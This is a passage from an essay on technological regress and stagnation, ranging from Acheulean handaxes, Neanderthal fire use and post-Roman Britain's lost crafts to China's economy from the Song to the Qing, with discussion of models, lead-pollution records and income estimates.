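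Key suggests instead that effective teaching kept the tools stable. Corbey and colleagues doubt that any copying could be accurate enough. People's copies typically differ from the original by 3 to 5 percent, and these errors compound. If random errors had a standard deviation of 3 percent, handaxe size would typically change by a factor of about 2.6 after 1,000 generations and by a factor of more than 10,000 after 100,000 generations. Since handaxes did not change this much, Corbey and colleagues propose that genes partly controlled their form, as they partly control the songs of some birds.

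They reject the alternative that handaxes kept their form because it worked, arguing that errors would have accumulated anyway. But toolmakers could have limited those errors if they noticed when a tool was awkward to use. If each generation corrected just a tenth of any departure from the handiest size, the same 3 percent error would produce a spread that levelled off at about 7 percent. Genetic control is possible, but constant size is weak evidence for it, and the variety at the Ethiopian sites counts against a rigid inherited template.

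Small, scattered populations could have kept invention rare and made losses common, as in Henrich's model. *Regional extinction(s) but continental persistence in European Acheulean culture* (Key, 2024) reports repeated breaks in handaxe-making in northern Europe but a continuous record in the south. Hominins were probably absent from the north during the coldest periods, so handaxe-making disappeared there until later arrivals brought it back. This regional regress did not require any group to forget how to make handaxes. Small populations alone do not explain why handaxes were similar across three continents, because the designs of isolated groups should have diverged.

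The tools' usefulness helps explain that similarity. At Namorotukunan, sharp flakes remained worth making as the landscape dried, and butchery marks on bone show one of their uses. But usefulness is only part of the explanation, because having a good enough tool does not prevent people from inventing a better one. Stone blades fixed in handles were valuable once hominins had them, yet nobody is known to have made them during the first two million years of toolmaking. The most plausible account is that handaxes worked, the next improvements needed more steps than one individual was likely to discover, and hominins with smaller brains and few neighbours rarely kept partial improvements long enough to build on them.

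### Southern African tools that came and went

Limited brains are a poor explanation for the slow innovation of later periods. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2009), in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change*, call the late Pleistocene "a great puzzle" because large-brained hominins lived in Africa and western Eurasia for perhaps 150,000 years while innovating slowly at best. Complex tools appeared in Africa after 100,000 years ago, but some soon disappeared.

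The best-known examples are two southern African industries, the Still Bay and the Howiesons Poort. The makers of the Still Bay, dated by Key to between 77,000 and 70,000 years ago, shaped thin stone points on both faces. At Blombos Cave, people also wore shell beads and engraved pieces of ochre around this time. The Howiesons Poort followed, by most estimates between about 65,000 and 60,000 years ago, although the dates at some sites are disputed. Its makers blunted one edge of small blades to mount them in handles or shafts, possibly including arrow shafts. Later people in the region went back to larger and less standardized tools. Small blunted blades became common again in Africa tens of thousands of years later. Archaeologists do not know whether people reinvented them or some group had kept the technique.

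People may have abandoned these tools because they hunted differently or moved camp more often, so the disappearance of a type of point does not establish that they forgot how to make it. Richerson and colleagues suggest that the complex tools could instead have been lost in a population crash. New weapons could have let people kill more game and multiply until they had killed too much of their prey.

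Timmermann, Wasay and Raia (2024), in *Phase synchronization between culture and climate forcing*, present a model in which such cycles occur. It follows population ρ, level of culture c, and the number of people K that the environment could feed without culture:

dρ/dt = αρ[1 − ρ/(K(1 + c))]

dc/dt = −λc + σξρ

dK/dt = −η(K − K₀) − μρ

In the first equation, population grows at a rate set by α until it reaches the limit of its food supply, and better techniques raise that limit. In the second, society loses a share λ of its culture in each time step and gains random innovations, ξ, which have a larger effect in larger populations. In the third, people deplete resources at rate μ while they recover toward their original level, K₀, at rate η.

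With the model's standard settings, innovation raises the population to about 60 times its level without innovation. Resources then run short, the population falls, and techniques decay faster than people invent them. Once resources recover, the cycle can start again. When Timmermann and colleagues made resources recover 10,000 times more slowly, the population collapsed after one boom and stayed at a minimum. When they removed cultural loss, the population stayed high even as resources dwindled.

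Timmermann and colleagues call their choice of values "rather arbitrary", so their model shows that the mechanism is coherent but not that it operated in southern Africa. Direct evidence for a crash is also lacking, since Powell and colleagues' genetic estimates show no large enough fall in population density. In the model, a society also loses the same share of its culture whether people use their skills every day or never.

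### Neanderthals and wildfires

A group can lose a skill simply by not using it, as a recent simulation about fire illustrates. At seven Neanderthal sites in Europe, burnt stone tools are scarcer in layers from cold periods, when people would have needed fire most. One hypothesis is that some groups could not light fires and took embers from wildfires, which lightning starts less often in cold, dry climates. Critics replied that Neanderthals would still have come across wildfires occasionally. In *Use it or lose it*, Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues (2025) modelled whether a group could have forgotten how to use wildfires.

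Their simulated group starts with n experts. Between wildfires the number falls to ne^(−t/τ) after t years, where τ is the forgetting time. The group loses the skill for good when it has fewer than one expert, so the longest gap it can survive is

t_max = τ ln n.

With 43 experts and a forgetting time of four years, the limit is 15 years. Doubling the number of experts adds less than three years, while doubling the forgetting time doubles the limit. This is why the number of experts mattered least in the simulations. The regularity of wildfires mattered most, because a single long gap can end the skill. If wildfires came every five years on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years, the group would have more than a 99 percent chance of keeping the skill for 1,000 years. With a standard deviation of five years, its chance would be below 2 percent.

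Arinyo i Prats and colleagues found that the group lost the skill under most of the combinations of values they tried, and concluded that loss was more likely than retention. That conclusion is too strong, since the share of combinations that end in loss depends on which values they included. They based the exponential curve for forgetting on studies of how quickly people lose the ability to perform cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Someone who has tended fires since childhood would probably forget more slowly. The model also assumes that campfires last only days or weeks, that using wildfire is too complicated for one person to reinvent, and that no neighbours can supply embers or instruction. But it restores all the experts after every wildfire, which makes loss less likely.

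Modern people have lost comparable skills. In a survey of 93 hunter-gatherer groups cited by Arinyo i Prats and colleagues, five could not make fire by traditional methods when ethnographers recorded their practices. One of the five, the Sirionó of Bolivia, said they had once known how. If all their fires went out, they raided nearby settlements for a new one. Having neighbours let them survive without the skill, but may also have given them less reason to relearn it.

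### Farming after the Ice Age

People had been hunter-gatherers for some 300,000 years, the whole history of *Homo sapiens*, before anyone is known to have farmed. Burke, Grove and colleagues (2025), in *The archaeology of climate change*, note that the first signs of domesticated plants and animals coincide with the start of the Holocene, the present warm period, about 12,000 years ago. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger argued in 2001 that farming was impossible in the last ice age. The climate was drier and swung sharply within decades or centuries, and the air held about a third less carbon dioxide, which slowed plant growth. Hunter-gatherers could move or change what they ate, but farmers would have needed a stable climate for many generations to improve their crops and learn to rely on them.

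The strongest evidence for a worldwide cause is that people separately domesticated plants in the Near East, China, New Guinea, Mexico, South America, eastern North America and sub-Saharan Africa, all within about 8,000 years. If farming had been equally likely to begin at any time in the last 100,000 years, the chance that it would begin in the Near East, China and sub-Saharan Africa all within the last 12,000 years would be less than one in 500. This calculation leaves out the Americas and New Guinea because people reached them partway through the 100,000 years.

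This calculation makes coincidence unlikely, but other things besides climate had changed worldwide. People had better tools for gathering and grinding seeds, and in some regions populations had grown. *Homo sapiens* had also lived through an earlier warm period, from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, and nobody is known to have farmed then. A stable, warm climate was therefore probably necessary for farming but not sufficient. Burke and colleagues similarly warn that the causal path from climate change to domestication is not always clear, despite the match in dates.

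If Richerson and colleagues are right, people were capable of farming but an outside constraint prevented it, and they began within a few thousand years after the constraint ended. That makes the long wait poor evidence that human inventiveness can run out. The stall still lasted several times the 20,000 years in the earlier examples, and people ended it without another society teaching them how to farm.

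A literate society of billions would be much less likely to stay at one level of technology for so long. Ice Age foragers numbered only a few million, could not write down what they knew, and rarely had enough spare food to support full-time inventors. A return to an unstable climate could make farming unreliable again, but a society that depends on farming to feed billions would be more likely to shrink or collapse than to stagnate.

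## The Western Roman Empire: what was lost and what came back

The fall of the Western Roman Empire is the best-studied collapse of a large farming society. In the second century AD, the whole Roman Empire stretched from Syria to northern Britain and had perhaps 60 million inhabitants. It split permanently into eastern and western halves in 395. Roman government in Britain ended around 410, and the last emperor in Italy lost his throne in 476. The eastern half, ruled from Constantinople, lasted until 1453.

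Nobody kept overall figures for production or trade, so historians estimate the decline from physical traces such as pollution, shipwrecks and broken pots. The estimated start of the decline varies by more than two centuries depending on which trace is used.

### Lead in ice and peat

The Romans got much of their silver from ores that also contained lead. At Rio Tinto in Spain, workers smelted crushed ore at about 1,200 °C for roughly ten hours, and lead escaped with the fumes. The wind carried a little of it to Greenland, where snow buried it in yearly layers.

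McConnell, Wilson and colleagues (2018), in *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars*, measured lead in 423 metres of ice, with about twelve samples for each year of the Roman period. Earlier researchers had relied on 18 samples for nineteen centuries. Lead emissions in the empire's first two centuries were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Roman Republic. They fell abruptly when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, struck in 165. During the wars and epidemics of the third century they reached their lowest level since 900 BC, and the first major recovery came only around AD 750.

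Lead pollution measures smelting, not the whole economy. When new silver was short, Roman emperors melted down old coins and paid in gold. The mines' location matters too. McConnell and colleagues estimate that a tonne of lead released east of the Rhine left up to five times as much in Greenland as a tonne released in southern Spain. Emissions therefore seem to drop sharply in AD 9, when Rome lost its mines east of the Rhine.

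The total amounts are much less certain than the trend. If all the lead came from Rio Tinto, the single core used in 2018 implied emissions of about 1,100 tonnes a year at the empire's height. *Pan-European atmospheric lead pollution, enhanced blood lead levels, and cognitive decline* (McConnell, Chellman and colleagues, 2025) used three cores and a newer wind model, and raised that figure to about 4,200 tonnes a year.

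Peat bogs, which lie much closer to the mines, also contain evidence of the decline. In *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives*, Delile, Dendievel and colleagues (2026) compared lead isotopes in 19 European peat records with those in about 7,000 ore samples. Their index is the average number of ore sources that match each peat sample. It was about 122 from 50 BC to AD 250, 63 over the next 250 years and 42 from 500 to 1000, below its Bronze Age level of 58. It later rose to about 91 and then 130. Because the index doesn't measure tonnage, a value half as large need not mean half as much metal. In one bog in central France, the index was higher in the early Middle Ages than under Rome, so mining may not have declined everywhere.

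The fall in lead began about 240 years before Roman rule in Britain ended. Miners kept working on a smaller scale during those years, so they had not forgotten how to smelt silver.

### Shipwrecks and broken pots

Historians count shipwrecks to estimate how much sea trade there was. *Developments in Mediterranean shipping and maritime trade* (Wilson, 2011) uses the archaeologist A. J. Parker's catalogue of 1,189 Mediterranean wrecks from before 1500. Known wrecks are most common around the time of Christ and much rarer after the second century. But the number of known wrecks is the number of voyages multiplied by the share that ended in a sinking and the share of those wrecks that archaeologists have found and dated.

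Each of these can change without any change in trade. Many Roman ships carried wine and oil in amphorae, large clay jars that survive in heaps on the seabed. Wooden barrels usually rot, so wrecks became harder to find when merchants switched to barrels. Many wrecks are also hard to date to within less than a century or two. When Wilson divided each vaguely dated wreck among all the centuries it might belong to, the peak moved to the first century AD. Wrecks are good evidence that trade shrank a great deal, but we can't use them to date or measure the decline reliably.

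Pots give a more detailed picture because people everywhere used them, broke them and threw the pieces away. *A Return to Prehistory?*, an excerpt from the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome* (2005), describes the loss in Britain as the starkest in the West. Potters all over Britain stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century, and nobody reintroduced it for almost 300 years. Builders also stopped using mortared stone and brick. A plain wheel-made bottle lay among the treasures in the early seventh-century royal ship burial at Sutton Hoo. It was probably a prized import, though a Roman peasant would have found it ordinary.

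Ward-Perkins argues that after Roman rule ended, Britain's economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came. Southern Britain in the late Iron Age had silver coins, regional potteries, coastal trading settlements and imported wine. It did not reliably have any of these again until about 700.

The decline was less severe elsewhere. Ward-Perkins describes how potters in northern Italy kept using the wheel but made fewer kinds of vessel, and by the seventh century the standard one was a simple round cooking pot. Potters in southern Italy and the Rhineland still sold practical wheel-made wares over fairly wide areas. North African potteries exported tableware until the late seventh century, though to fewer and richer customers.

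Pottery can mislead about dates. Archaeologists long assumed that mass production in Britain stopped around 400, partly because few new coins arrived after 402. They therefore dated any layer with late Roman pots to 400 or earlier, which made the end of production look more sudden than it was. They have since identified pottery made in Dorset in the early fifth century and coins that arrived in the 410s. People may also have switched to wooden or leather vessels, which rarely survive.

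Evidence from towns is equally disputed. Excavators at Wroxeter, near the Welsh border, claimed that people maintained a Roman town there well into the fifth and sixth centuries, at first with major stone buildings. Lane reviews the objections in *Wroxeter and the end of Roman Britain*. Critics accept that people built some timber structures after 400, but suggest that a supposed foundation for a massive building was left by later people digging for stone.

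### Metalworking at Aldborough

The strongest recent evidence against a total collapse in Britain comes from Aldborough, a Roman town in Yorkshire near large lead deposits. *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700* (Loveluck, Millett and colleagues, 2025) analyses a sediment core almost six metres long, taken from an old river channel 500 metres from the town. It compares metal levels in the core with levels of titanium, which comes from natural dust, to separate pollution from ordinary soil.

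Iron pollution dipped only slightly after Roman rule ended, then rose until the middle of the sixth century. It fell sharply in the following decades and recovered in the early seventh century. Lead smelting also continued, but on a small scale. Loveluck and colleagues conclude that "islands" of metalworkers survived and still used Roman methods, including coal as a fuel. They suggest that the sharp fall may reflect the plague that began in the 540s, since ancient DNA places the disease in eastern England at about that time.

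The upper part of the core, from about 1100 to 1700, matches written records of booms and slumps in Yorkshire lead. That supports the method, but the earlier dates are much less precise. Loveluck and colleagues excluded one radiocarbon date as an outlier, at a depth of 1.02 metres, very close to where their model places the early sixth century. They measured the metals in slices two centimetres thick, and the sediment from the mid-fourth to the early sixth century is only about nine centimetres thick, so the claim that production continued after 410 depends on four or five slices, each covering some 40 years. Floods might also have washed older waste from Roman workshops into the channel, and comparing the metals with titanium would not correct for this.

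The finding that some metalworking continued is still plausible, because farmers needed ploughs and knives. The University of Cambridge went further than the paper, announcing the study with a headline about Britain's economy having "boomed" after the Romans. Evidence from one site cannot establish that the whole economy boomed. The evidence from Aldborough is also compatible with Ward-Perkins's account of pottery, since smiths could supply a district with iron after the market for cheap factory-made pots had disappeared.

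### Skills without customers

Ward-Perkins suggests that potters forgot a tool as useful as the wheel because too few consumers remained to support specialists, though he admits that this is "hard to credit". A simple calculation makes it more believable. Suppose that a potter must sell 2,500 pots a year to make a living, and that 2,000 households within reach each buy five. The district can support four potters. If half the households disappear and the rest, now short of coins, buy only one pot a year, sales fall from 10,000 to 1,000, which is too few to support even one potter, although half the households remain.

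These numbers are invented, but such a threshold does exist. Someone who makes a few pots between harvests has little reason to buy a wheel and spend years mastering it. Once the last professionals die, nobody is left to teach the craft. This loss would be much faster than the gradual one in Henrich's model, and would depend on the number of buyers instead of learners. Greek writing probably disappeared in a similar way after the palaces that employed scribes fell.

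Migration is another possible explanation, because settlers from northern Germany and Scandinavia brought their own tradition of handmade pots. But it does not explain western Britain, where few of them settled and people made little pottery of any kind.

In other crafts, the knowledge disappeared from one region but survived in a neighboring one. The monk Bede, writing in the early eighth century, reported that the abbot Benedict Biscop had to bring masons from Gaul in the 670s to build a stone church in the Roman style at Monkwearmouth. Biscop later sent for Gaulish glassmakers, who taught their craft to the English. Western Europe had also largely lost access to Ptolemy's *Almagest*, the main work of Greek astronomy, but scholars in Constantinople kept copies and others in Baghdad translated it into Arabic. It became widely available in Latin only in the twelfth century, when it was translated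 from Arabic in Spain.

| Technique or knowledge | What happened | How it returned |
|---|---|---|
| Potter's wheel in Britain | Professionals lost their customers, then the skill died out | Reintroduced around 700 |
| Mortared stone and window glass in Britain | The skills lapsed there but survived in Gaul | Foreign craftsmen, from about 600 |
| Large-scale silver mining | Output fell, though miners kept the skills | New mines and mints, from the seventh century |
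| Advanced Greek astronomy | The Latin West lost access to it | Translations, mainly in the twelfth century |

Monasteries preserved many texts, but copying a text does not preserve a craft such as making Roman concrete. A monk could copy a treatise on building without ever having mixed mortar, and the treatise might leave out something that every builder knew at the time.

### What happened to Roman concrete

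Roman builders made concrete from water, rubble, quicklime (burned limestone) and pozzolana, a volcanic ash found near Naples and Rome. The ash reacts with lime and water to form a strong binder that hardens even under water. Ordinary lime mortar hardens mainly by absorbing carbon dioxide from the air, so it sets slowly and does badly in the sea. The Romans used concrete for harbour piers and for the dome of the Pantheon in Rome, which is 43 metres across and dates from about AD 126.

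The architect Vitruvius, writing in the first century BC, recommended mixing pozzolana with lime. Scholars took this to mean slaked lime, quicklime already soaked in water. But Roman concrete is full of small white lumps of lime, and according to Scientific American, researchers had attributed these to incomplete mixing.

In 2023 a team led by Admir Masic of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed a different explanation, that Roman builders mixed dry quicklime with the ash and then added water. This method, called hot mixing because quicklime gives off a great deal of heat when it meets water, leaves porous lumps of lime in the concrete. If a crack later lets water in, the water dissolves calcium from the lumps and deposits it as new mineral, which can fill the crack. The team made concrete this way, cracked it and ran water through it. The cracks sealed within two weeks, while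 those in a sample made without quicklime never sealed.

That experiment showed that hot mixing could work, but not that the Romans had used it. Better evidence came from a building site at Pompeii that the eruption of Vesuvius buried in AD 79. According to MIT News, Masic and colleagues sampled piles of dry material, an unfinished wall, completed walls and repairs to older mortar, and found intact fragments of quicklime. Workers had evidently mixed quicklime into the dry ash before adding water. The cracks and pores in the finished material also fit hot mixing, according to Nature Asia's (2025) summary of the study.

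It is unclear how common the method was. Live Science notes that Pliny the Elder, writing in the same century, described how quicklime reacts with water, so educated Romans knew that the reaction gives off heat. Vitruvius may have described another method or left out a step, or later readers may have misunderstood the passage.

People forgot less than is sometimes claimed. Builders on the Continent went on burning lime and making mortar, and monks copied Vitruvius, whose advice to use volcanic ash survives in a manuscript from about 800. Medieval builders often mixed quicklime directly with sand and water, and their mortars contain white lumps like those in Roman concrete. Byzantine builders put crushed brick in mortar, where it reacts with lime much as volcanic ash does. They finished the church of Hagia Sophia in Constantinople in 537, with a brick dome about 31 metres wide.

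The West mainly lost the practice of building enormous vaults and harbours from volcanic-ash concrete. These structures required shiploads of ash, timber moulds and large gangs of trained labourers, and few post-Roman kings needed such structures or could afford them. Builders may also have lost unwritten practical knowledge about proportions and timing. When the engineer John Smeaton needed mortar that would set in seawater for the Eddystone lighthouse in the 1750s, he tested various mixtures and chose lime with Italian volcanic ash. By then builders could buy the ash and knew what it did, so he did not have to rediscover it.

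The Romans may never have known that their concrete could heal itself. Builders could see that some mixtures lasted, but they had no way of knowing that calcium was moving through the cracks. Modern admiration for Roman concrete is also based on the buildings that survived, since the worst ones fell down long ago. Much modern concrete fails because the steel bars inside it rust, a problem Roman concrete didn't have because it contained no steel.

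### Mills and ploughs

Some techniques spread while others disappeared. The Romans had used water mills widely, and mills later became common in places Rome had never ruled. Tree rings date a tidal mill at Nendrum, in the north of Ireland, to 619, when potters in England had not yet gone back to using the wheel. In 1086 the Domesday Book, a survey of property in England, listed some 6,000 mills, or roughly one for every 300 people. Roman Britain probably had far fewer, though archaeologists have no comparable survey for it.

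The heavy plough also spread during these centuries. It has an iron blade that cuts the soil vertically, a share that cuts it horizontally, and a curved board that turns the slice over. Farmers could use it on wet clay, which the lighter ploughs of the Mediterranean only scratched. Roman Britain already had some of the parts, and archaeologists have found a seventh-century heavy plough blade in Kent. Heavy ploughs became usual in much of northern Europe only around 1000.

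Both inventions needed only local demand. A village always has grain to grind, and a lord or monastery could pay for a mill that served its own tenants. A pottery that sold cheap goods over a hundred kilometres, by contrast, needed safe roads, coins and many customers. This may be why western Europeans could improve how they grew and ground grain after long-distance trade had shrunk. By the twelfth century, their farming methods suited the north better than Rome's had, so the regress in other crafts had not stopped them from inventing.

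### Tainter's theory of falling returns

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Joseph Tainter offered one explanation for why the markets and the state behind them failed. He argued that societies solve problems by becoming more complex, for example by adding officials, soldiers and specialists. This takes labour and resources. Societies tend to adopt the easiest and most useful solutions first, so each addition brings less benefit than the one before.

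In Tainter's model, as a society grows beyond a moderate level of complexity, the benefits rise ever more slowly to a peak and then fall. Eventually they return to where they were at that moderate level, but the society now has to maintain far more complexity. At that point people lose little by letting the structure break up, and a shock they would once have absorbed can bring it down. Tainter therefore treats collapse as a way of saving resources.

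Rome's early conquests paid for themselves, and after seizing the treasury of Macedon in 167 BC the Romans stopped taxing citizens in Italy directly. When expansion slowed, the empire had to fund the defense of its long frontiers from each year's harvests. Emperors put less silver in the coins, then enlarged the army and bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them. Tainter argues that many peasants had so little to gain from the empire that they did not defend it.

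The survival of the eastern half is a serious objection to Tainter's theory. The East had the same laws, similar taxes and an equally elaborate bureaucracy, yet it outlived the West by almost a thousand years. Tainter answers that the East was richer and easier to defend, and that it later survived a crisis in the seventh century by simplifying its army and administration. But if wealth and geography decided which half survived, falling returns were at most one cause among several. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody has measured the benefits of Roman complexity independently of the collapse that their decline is supposed to explain.

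Even if Tainter is right about Rome, his theory is more about institutions than techniques. It can explain why people stopped paying for an army or a giant dome, but it does not imply that they would be unable to rebuild.

### How long recovery took

Recovery times depend on which activity historians choose, and on whether they look for a return of the technique or of the Roman scale.

| Indicator | Decline or last example | Recovery | Approximate gap |
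|---|---|---|---|
| Mortared stone buildings in England | Early fifth century | About 600 | 200 years |
| Wheel-made pottery in Britain | Early fifth century | About 700 | Almost 300 years |
| Lead pollution in Swedish lakes | About 400 | About 900 | 500 years |
| Lead pollution in Greenland, first major recovery | 165 | About 750 | 585 years |
| A dome as wide as the Pantheon's | About 126 | 1436, in Florence | 1,300 years |

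The Swedish figures come from *The Medieval Metal Industry Was the Cradle* (Brännvall, Bindler and colleagues, 1999), which reports almost no airborne pollution in four lakes between 400 and 900, then a permanent increase. The lakes are far north of France, so they may not show smaller revivals there.

The ice-core researchers give two dates for when lead pollution returned to Roman levels. McConnell, Chellman and colleagues (2019), in *Pervasive Arctic lead pollution suggests substantial growth in medieval silver production*, examined 13 cores and found that lead exceeded those levels for about 45 years in the eighth century, when a mint opened beside the silver mines at Melle in western France. Pollution then fell sharply between about 815 and 835. In 2025 McConnell and colleagues wrote that lead did not exceed its Roman levels until the early second millennium, perhaps because they did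 not count such a short peak. Lead pollution therefore took either about 600 years or more than 800 to recover.

Large domes took the longest to return, but they are the weakest evidence of lost ability, since few patrons in the intervening centuries wanted anything so large. Filippo Brunelleschi built Florence's dome from brick, using a new method that did not need a full wooden frame beneath it.

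The gap in basic crafts lasted two or three centuries in Britain and was shorter or absent on much of the Continent. Britain recovered largely through outsiders, who only had to cross the Channel. Miners in France and Germany revived their own industry with skills that had never died out. Gaul, Constantinople and Baghdad could all supply what others had lost, so these gaps were probably much shorter than they would have been if no region had been spared.

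## China from the Song to the Qing: centuries without an industrial revolution

Unlike western Europe, which lost crafts when Roman markets shrank, China after about 1100 kept its markets, its literate government and almost all of its techniques. Its population grew, yet it did not industrialize until machines arrived from abroad in the nineteenth century. It had about 115 million people in 1100, linked by canals and printed books, so it is the best available test of whether a large and literate society can stall.

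The Song dynasty ruled from 960 to 1279, though invaders took the north in 1127. The Mongol Yuan dynasty followed, then the Ming (1368–1644) and the Qing (1644–1912). Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science, asked why a country so far ahead under the Song had no scientific or industrial revolution of its own. Historians call this the Needham question.

### Technology around 1100

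Ironworkers in eleventh-century China widely smelted with coke, a purified coal, some seven centuries before British ironmasters did. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, list other Song techniques that later mattered in Europe. Shipbuilders made ocean-going junks larger and more seaworthy than any European ship. Farmers used seed drills and planted quick-ripening rice from Champa, in what is now Vietnam. People were using spinning wheels by the thirteenth century and later powered spinning machinery from a central source.

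Printers carved whole pages into wooden blocks, and in the 1040s a craftsman named Bi Sheng made movable type from baked clay. A military manual of 1044 gave recipes for gunpowder. The official Shen Kuo described a magnetic compass needle in 1088, and ships' pilots used compasses by the early twelfth century.

Another official, Su Song, finished an astronomical clock tower about 12 metres high in the capital, Kaifeng, in the 1090s. Water filled one scoop of a large wheel at a time, and levers held the wheel still until the scoop was heavy enough to trip them. The wheel's regular motion turned a model of the heavens. The invaders of 1127 took the clock apart and carried it north. Su Song had left an illustrated book about it, but his son could not build another from the text. Chinese engineers made other clocks driven by water or sand until the fourteenth century, but this kind of mechanism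 fell out of use, and the court received European clocks as novelties around 1600. The loss was a small case of regress, in a craft that depended on one patron and a handful of specialists.

The scale of Song industry is much less certain than its techniques. The historian Robert Hartwell estimated iron output in 1078 at about 114,000 tonnes. Asia for Educators' *Song Dynasty China* gives the same figure in short tons (125,000) and calls it a sixfold increase since 800. But no record of total output survives. Hartwell's estimate is about 35 times the only recorded amount, some 3,300 tonnes that the state received. He treated this amount as a 10 percent tax on one part of the industry, which would put that part's output at 33,000 tonnes, and made further assumptions about the rest.

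Critics dispute those steps. The sources conflict on whether the figures are taxes or other receipts, and data for several important iron districts are missing. Some scholars took the receipts to be the entire output, but that would amount to about 30 grams of iron per person a year, far too little for a country that ploughed with iron and equipped a large army. Output was probably well above 3,300 tonnes, but 114,000 tonnes is only one possible estimate.

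### Income over nine centuries

*China, Europe, and the Great Divergence* (Broadberry, Guan and Li, 2018) estimates Chinese income per person from 980 to 1840, working backward from a benchmark for 1840 with records of farmland, crop yields, population and government. According to a passage quoted in *The divergence over the Great Divergence is narrowing* (Batson, 2017), China was richer than Britain around 1090, but Britain had caught up by 1400.

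Solar (2021), in *China's GDP*, found a serious error in the 2018 series, which implied that government made up more than 35 percent of the economy in the early Ming, even though soldiers then earned about as much as day labourers and many grew their own food. The table gives Solar's revised figures in 1990 international dollars, which adjust for differences in prices. About 400 is bare subsistence. The figures for China's richest region assume that it was always at 1.75 times the national average.

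| Year | China | China's richest region | Britain | Richest European country compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1020 | 902 | 1,579 | no estimate | no estimate |
| 1090 | 733 | 1,283 | 723 | no estimate |
| 1400 | 600 | 1,050 | 1,045 | 1,570 (Italy) |
| 1500 | 637 | 1,115 | 1,068 | 1,408 (Italy) |
| 1600 | 632 | 1,106 | 1,077 | 1,825 (Netherlands) |
| 1700 | 874 | 1,530 | 1,563 | 1,849 (Netherlands) |
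| 1800 | 576 | 1,008 | 2,080 | 2,080 (Britain) |
| 1850 | 535 | 936 | 2,997 | 2,997 (Britain) |

In *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence: A Restatement*, Broadberry, Guan and Li (2021) accepted the error and lowered their Ming figures by an average of 13.8 percent and their Song and Qing figures by less than 3 percent. They still conclude that China's richest region kept up with Europe's richest country until about 1700. Solar's figures put the region 20 to 40 percent behind already under the Ming.

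Estimated income was high around 1700, after a civil war had killed perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the population and left survivors with more land. Solar doubts that people were so well off, because historians describe a depression from 1660 to 1690 and because the population estimate for 1700 may be too low, which would make the estimate of income per person too high. Without this peak, Europe may have begun to pull ahead in the fifteenth or sixteenth century. Broadberry and colleagues reply that most rival population estimates are close to theirs. Broadberry and Zhai also use a separate series for the Yangzi Delta, built from local records, which puts that region ahead of Britain until the end of the seventeenth century. Either way, income fell by about a third during the Qing, while Britain's rose.

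Income per person is a poor measure of technology in a farming society, because better techniques may feed more people instead of making each one richer. Under the Northern Song, when invention flourished, population grew by 0.87 percent a year and income per person fell slightly. Broadberry and Zhai therefore estimate productivity, meaning the part of economic growth that remains after they subtract the growth of inputs:

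productivity growth = output growth − (0.4 × labour + 0.2 × education + 0.2 × capital + 0.2 × land).

They find that productivity rose by 0.13 percent a year under the Northern Song and fell by 0.18 percent a year under the Ming. Both results depend on their measure of education, which is the number of book titles. Their book data begin in 1131, and they set growth to zero for earlier years. Publishers issued many more titles under the Ming, which the formula treats as a larger input and therefore as lower productivity. The last column below shows the results recalculated assuming education grew only as fast as population.

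| Period | Income per person (% a year) | Productivity as published | Productivity if education tracked population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 980s–1120s | −0.09 | +0.13 | −0.04 |
| 1120s–1400s | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.01 |
| 1400s–1620s | +0.03 | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| 1620s–1690s | +0.20 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| 1690s–1840s | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.15 |

On this assumption, productivity barely changed from the Song to the late Ming, but it still declined under the Qing. The capital estimates are also weak, because Broadberry and Zhai assume that capital grew at the same rate as output.

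### Counting inventions

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, dates the slowdown far earlier. Huang and Chinese colleagues built a database of inventions from Needham's volumes and a history of science by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It has 10,350 entries from the fifth century BC to the nineteenth century AD, according to *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023), a report by Jesus College, Cambridge, of a lecture by Huang. Huang finds that inventions per person peaked between 220 and 580, when China was split into rival kingdoms. *Lessons of History* (2023), from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, reports two later declines, beginning in the sixth and thirteenth centuries.

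Dividing inventions by population can change which century looks more inventive. A century with 300 inventions among 50 million people scores 6 per million, while one with 500 inventions among 100 million scores 5, although it added more to what people knew. The early population figures are also unreliable. The registered population fell from some 56 million in 157 to 16 million in 280, largely because divided and weakened governments could not count everyone. Historians correct for this, but if their estimates for the divided period are still too low, that period will look too inventive.

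The lecture's audience raised the population problem and objected that Huang gave every invention equal weight. In the ChinaTalk interview *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang says that the divided period still ranks first when important inventions count for more. That ranking depends on judgments about which inventions are important and which dynasty each belongs to. Huang credits the Song with inventing gunpowder, printing and the compass, but the oldest dated printed book is from 868, almost a century before the Song, and writers mentioned gunpowder-like mixtures at about the same time.

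Counts also reflect what their compilers looked for. According to the Society for the History of Technology, a 1908 German chronology of inventions listed gunpowder as Chinese but the compass as only possibly Chinese. Needham set out to correct such neglect and paid special attention to cases where China had been ahead of Europe. These cases were rarer after 1500, when Europe was advancing quickly, so a database drawn from Needham's work may exaggerate the later decline.

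Broadberry and Zhai compare the trend in a different count, of 850 notable Chinese scientists between 980 and 1840, with that of a British list. Britain's number grows faster than China's only from the seventeenth century, which puts the turning point a thousand years later than the other count does. The evidence for a slowdown after about 1300 is mainly that historians can name few later Chinese inventions comparable to those of the Song.

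### Cheap labour and a shrinking surplus

The historian Mark Elvin argued in 1973 that China had fallen into a "high-level equilibrium trap". Farmers had taken traditional methods nearly as far as they could go. As population grew on limited land, labour became cheap and materials became expensive, so merchants had little reason to pay for labour-saving machines. The surplus above subsistence also shrank, leaving people less to invest or to spend on manufactured goods.

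Suppose, for example, that L million people produce enough food for 20√L million. With 100 million people, output feeds 200 million, so the surplus equals what the people eat themselves. With 225 million, output feeds 300 million, and the surplus per person is two-thirds smaller. At 400 million there is no surplus. If better farming then raises output by 10 percent, population can grow to 484 million before the surplus disappears again. Such an improvement brings only temporary relief, and a country could stay in this condition until someone invented something far more productive, such as chemical fertilizer.

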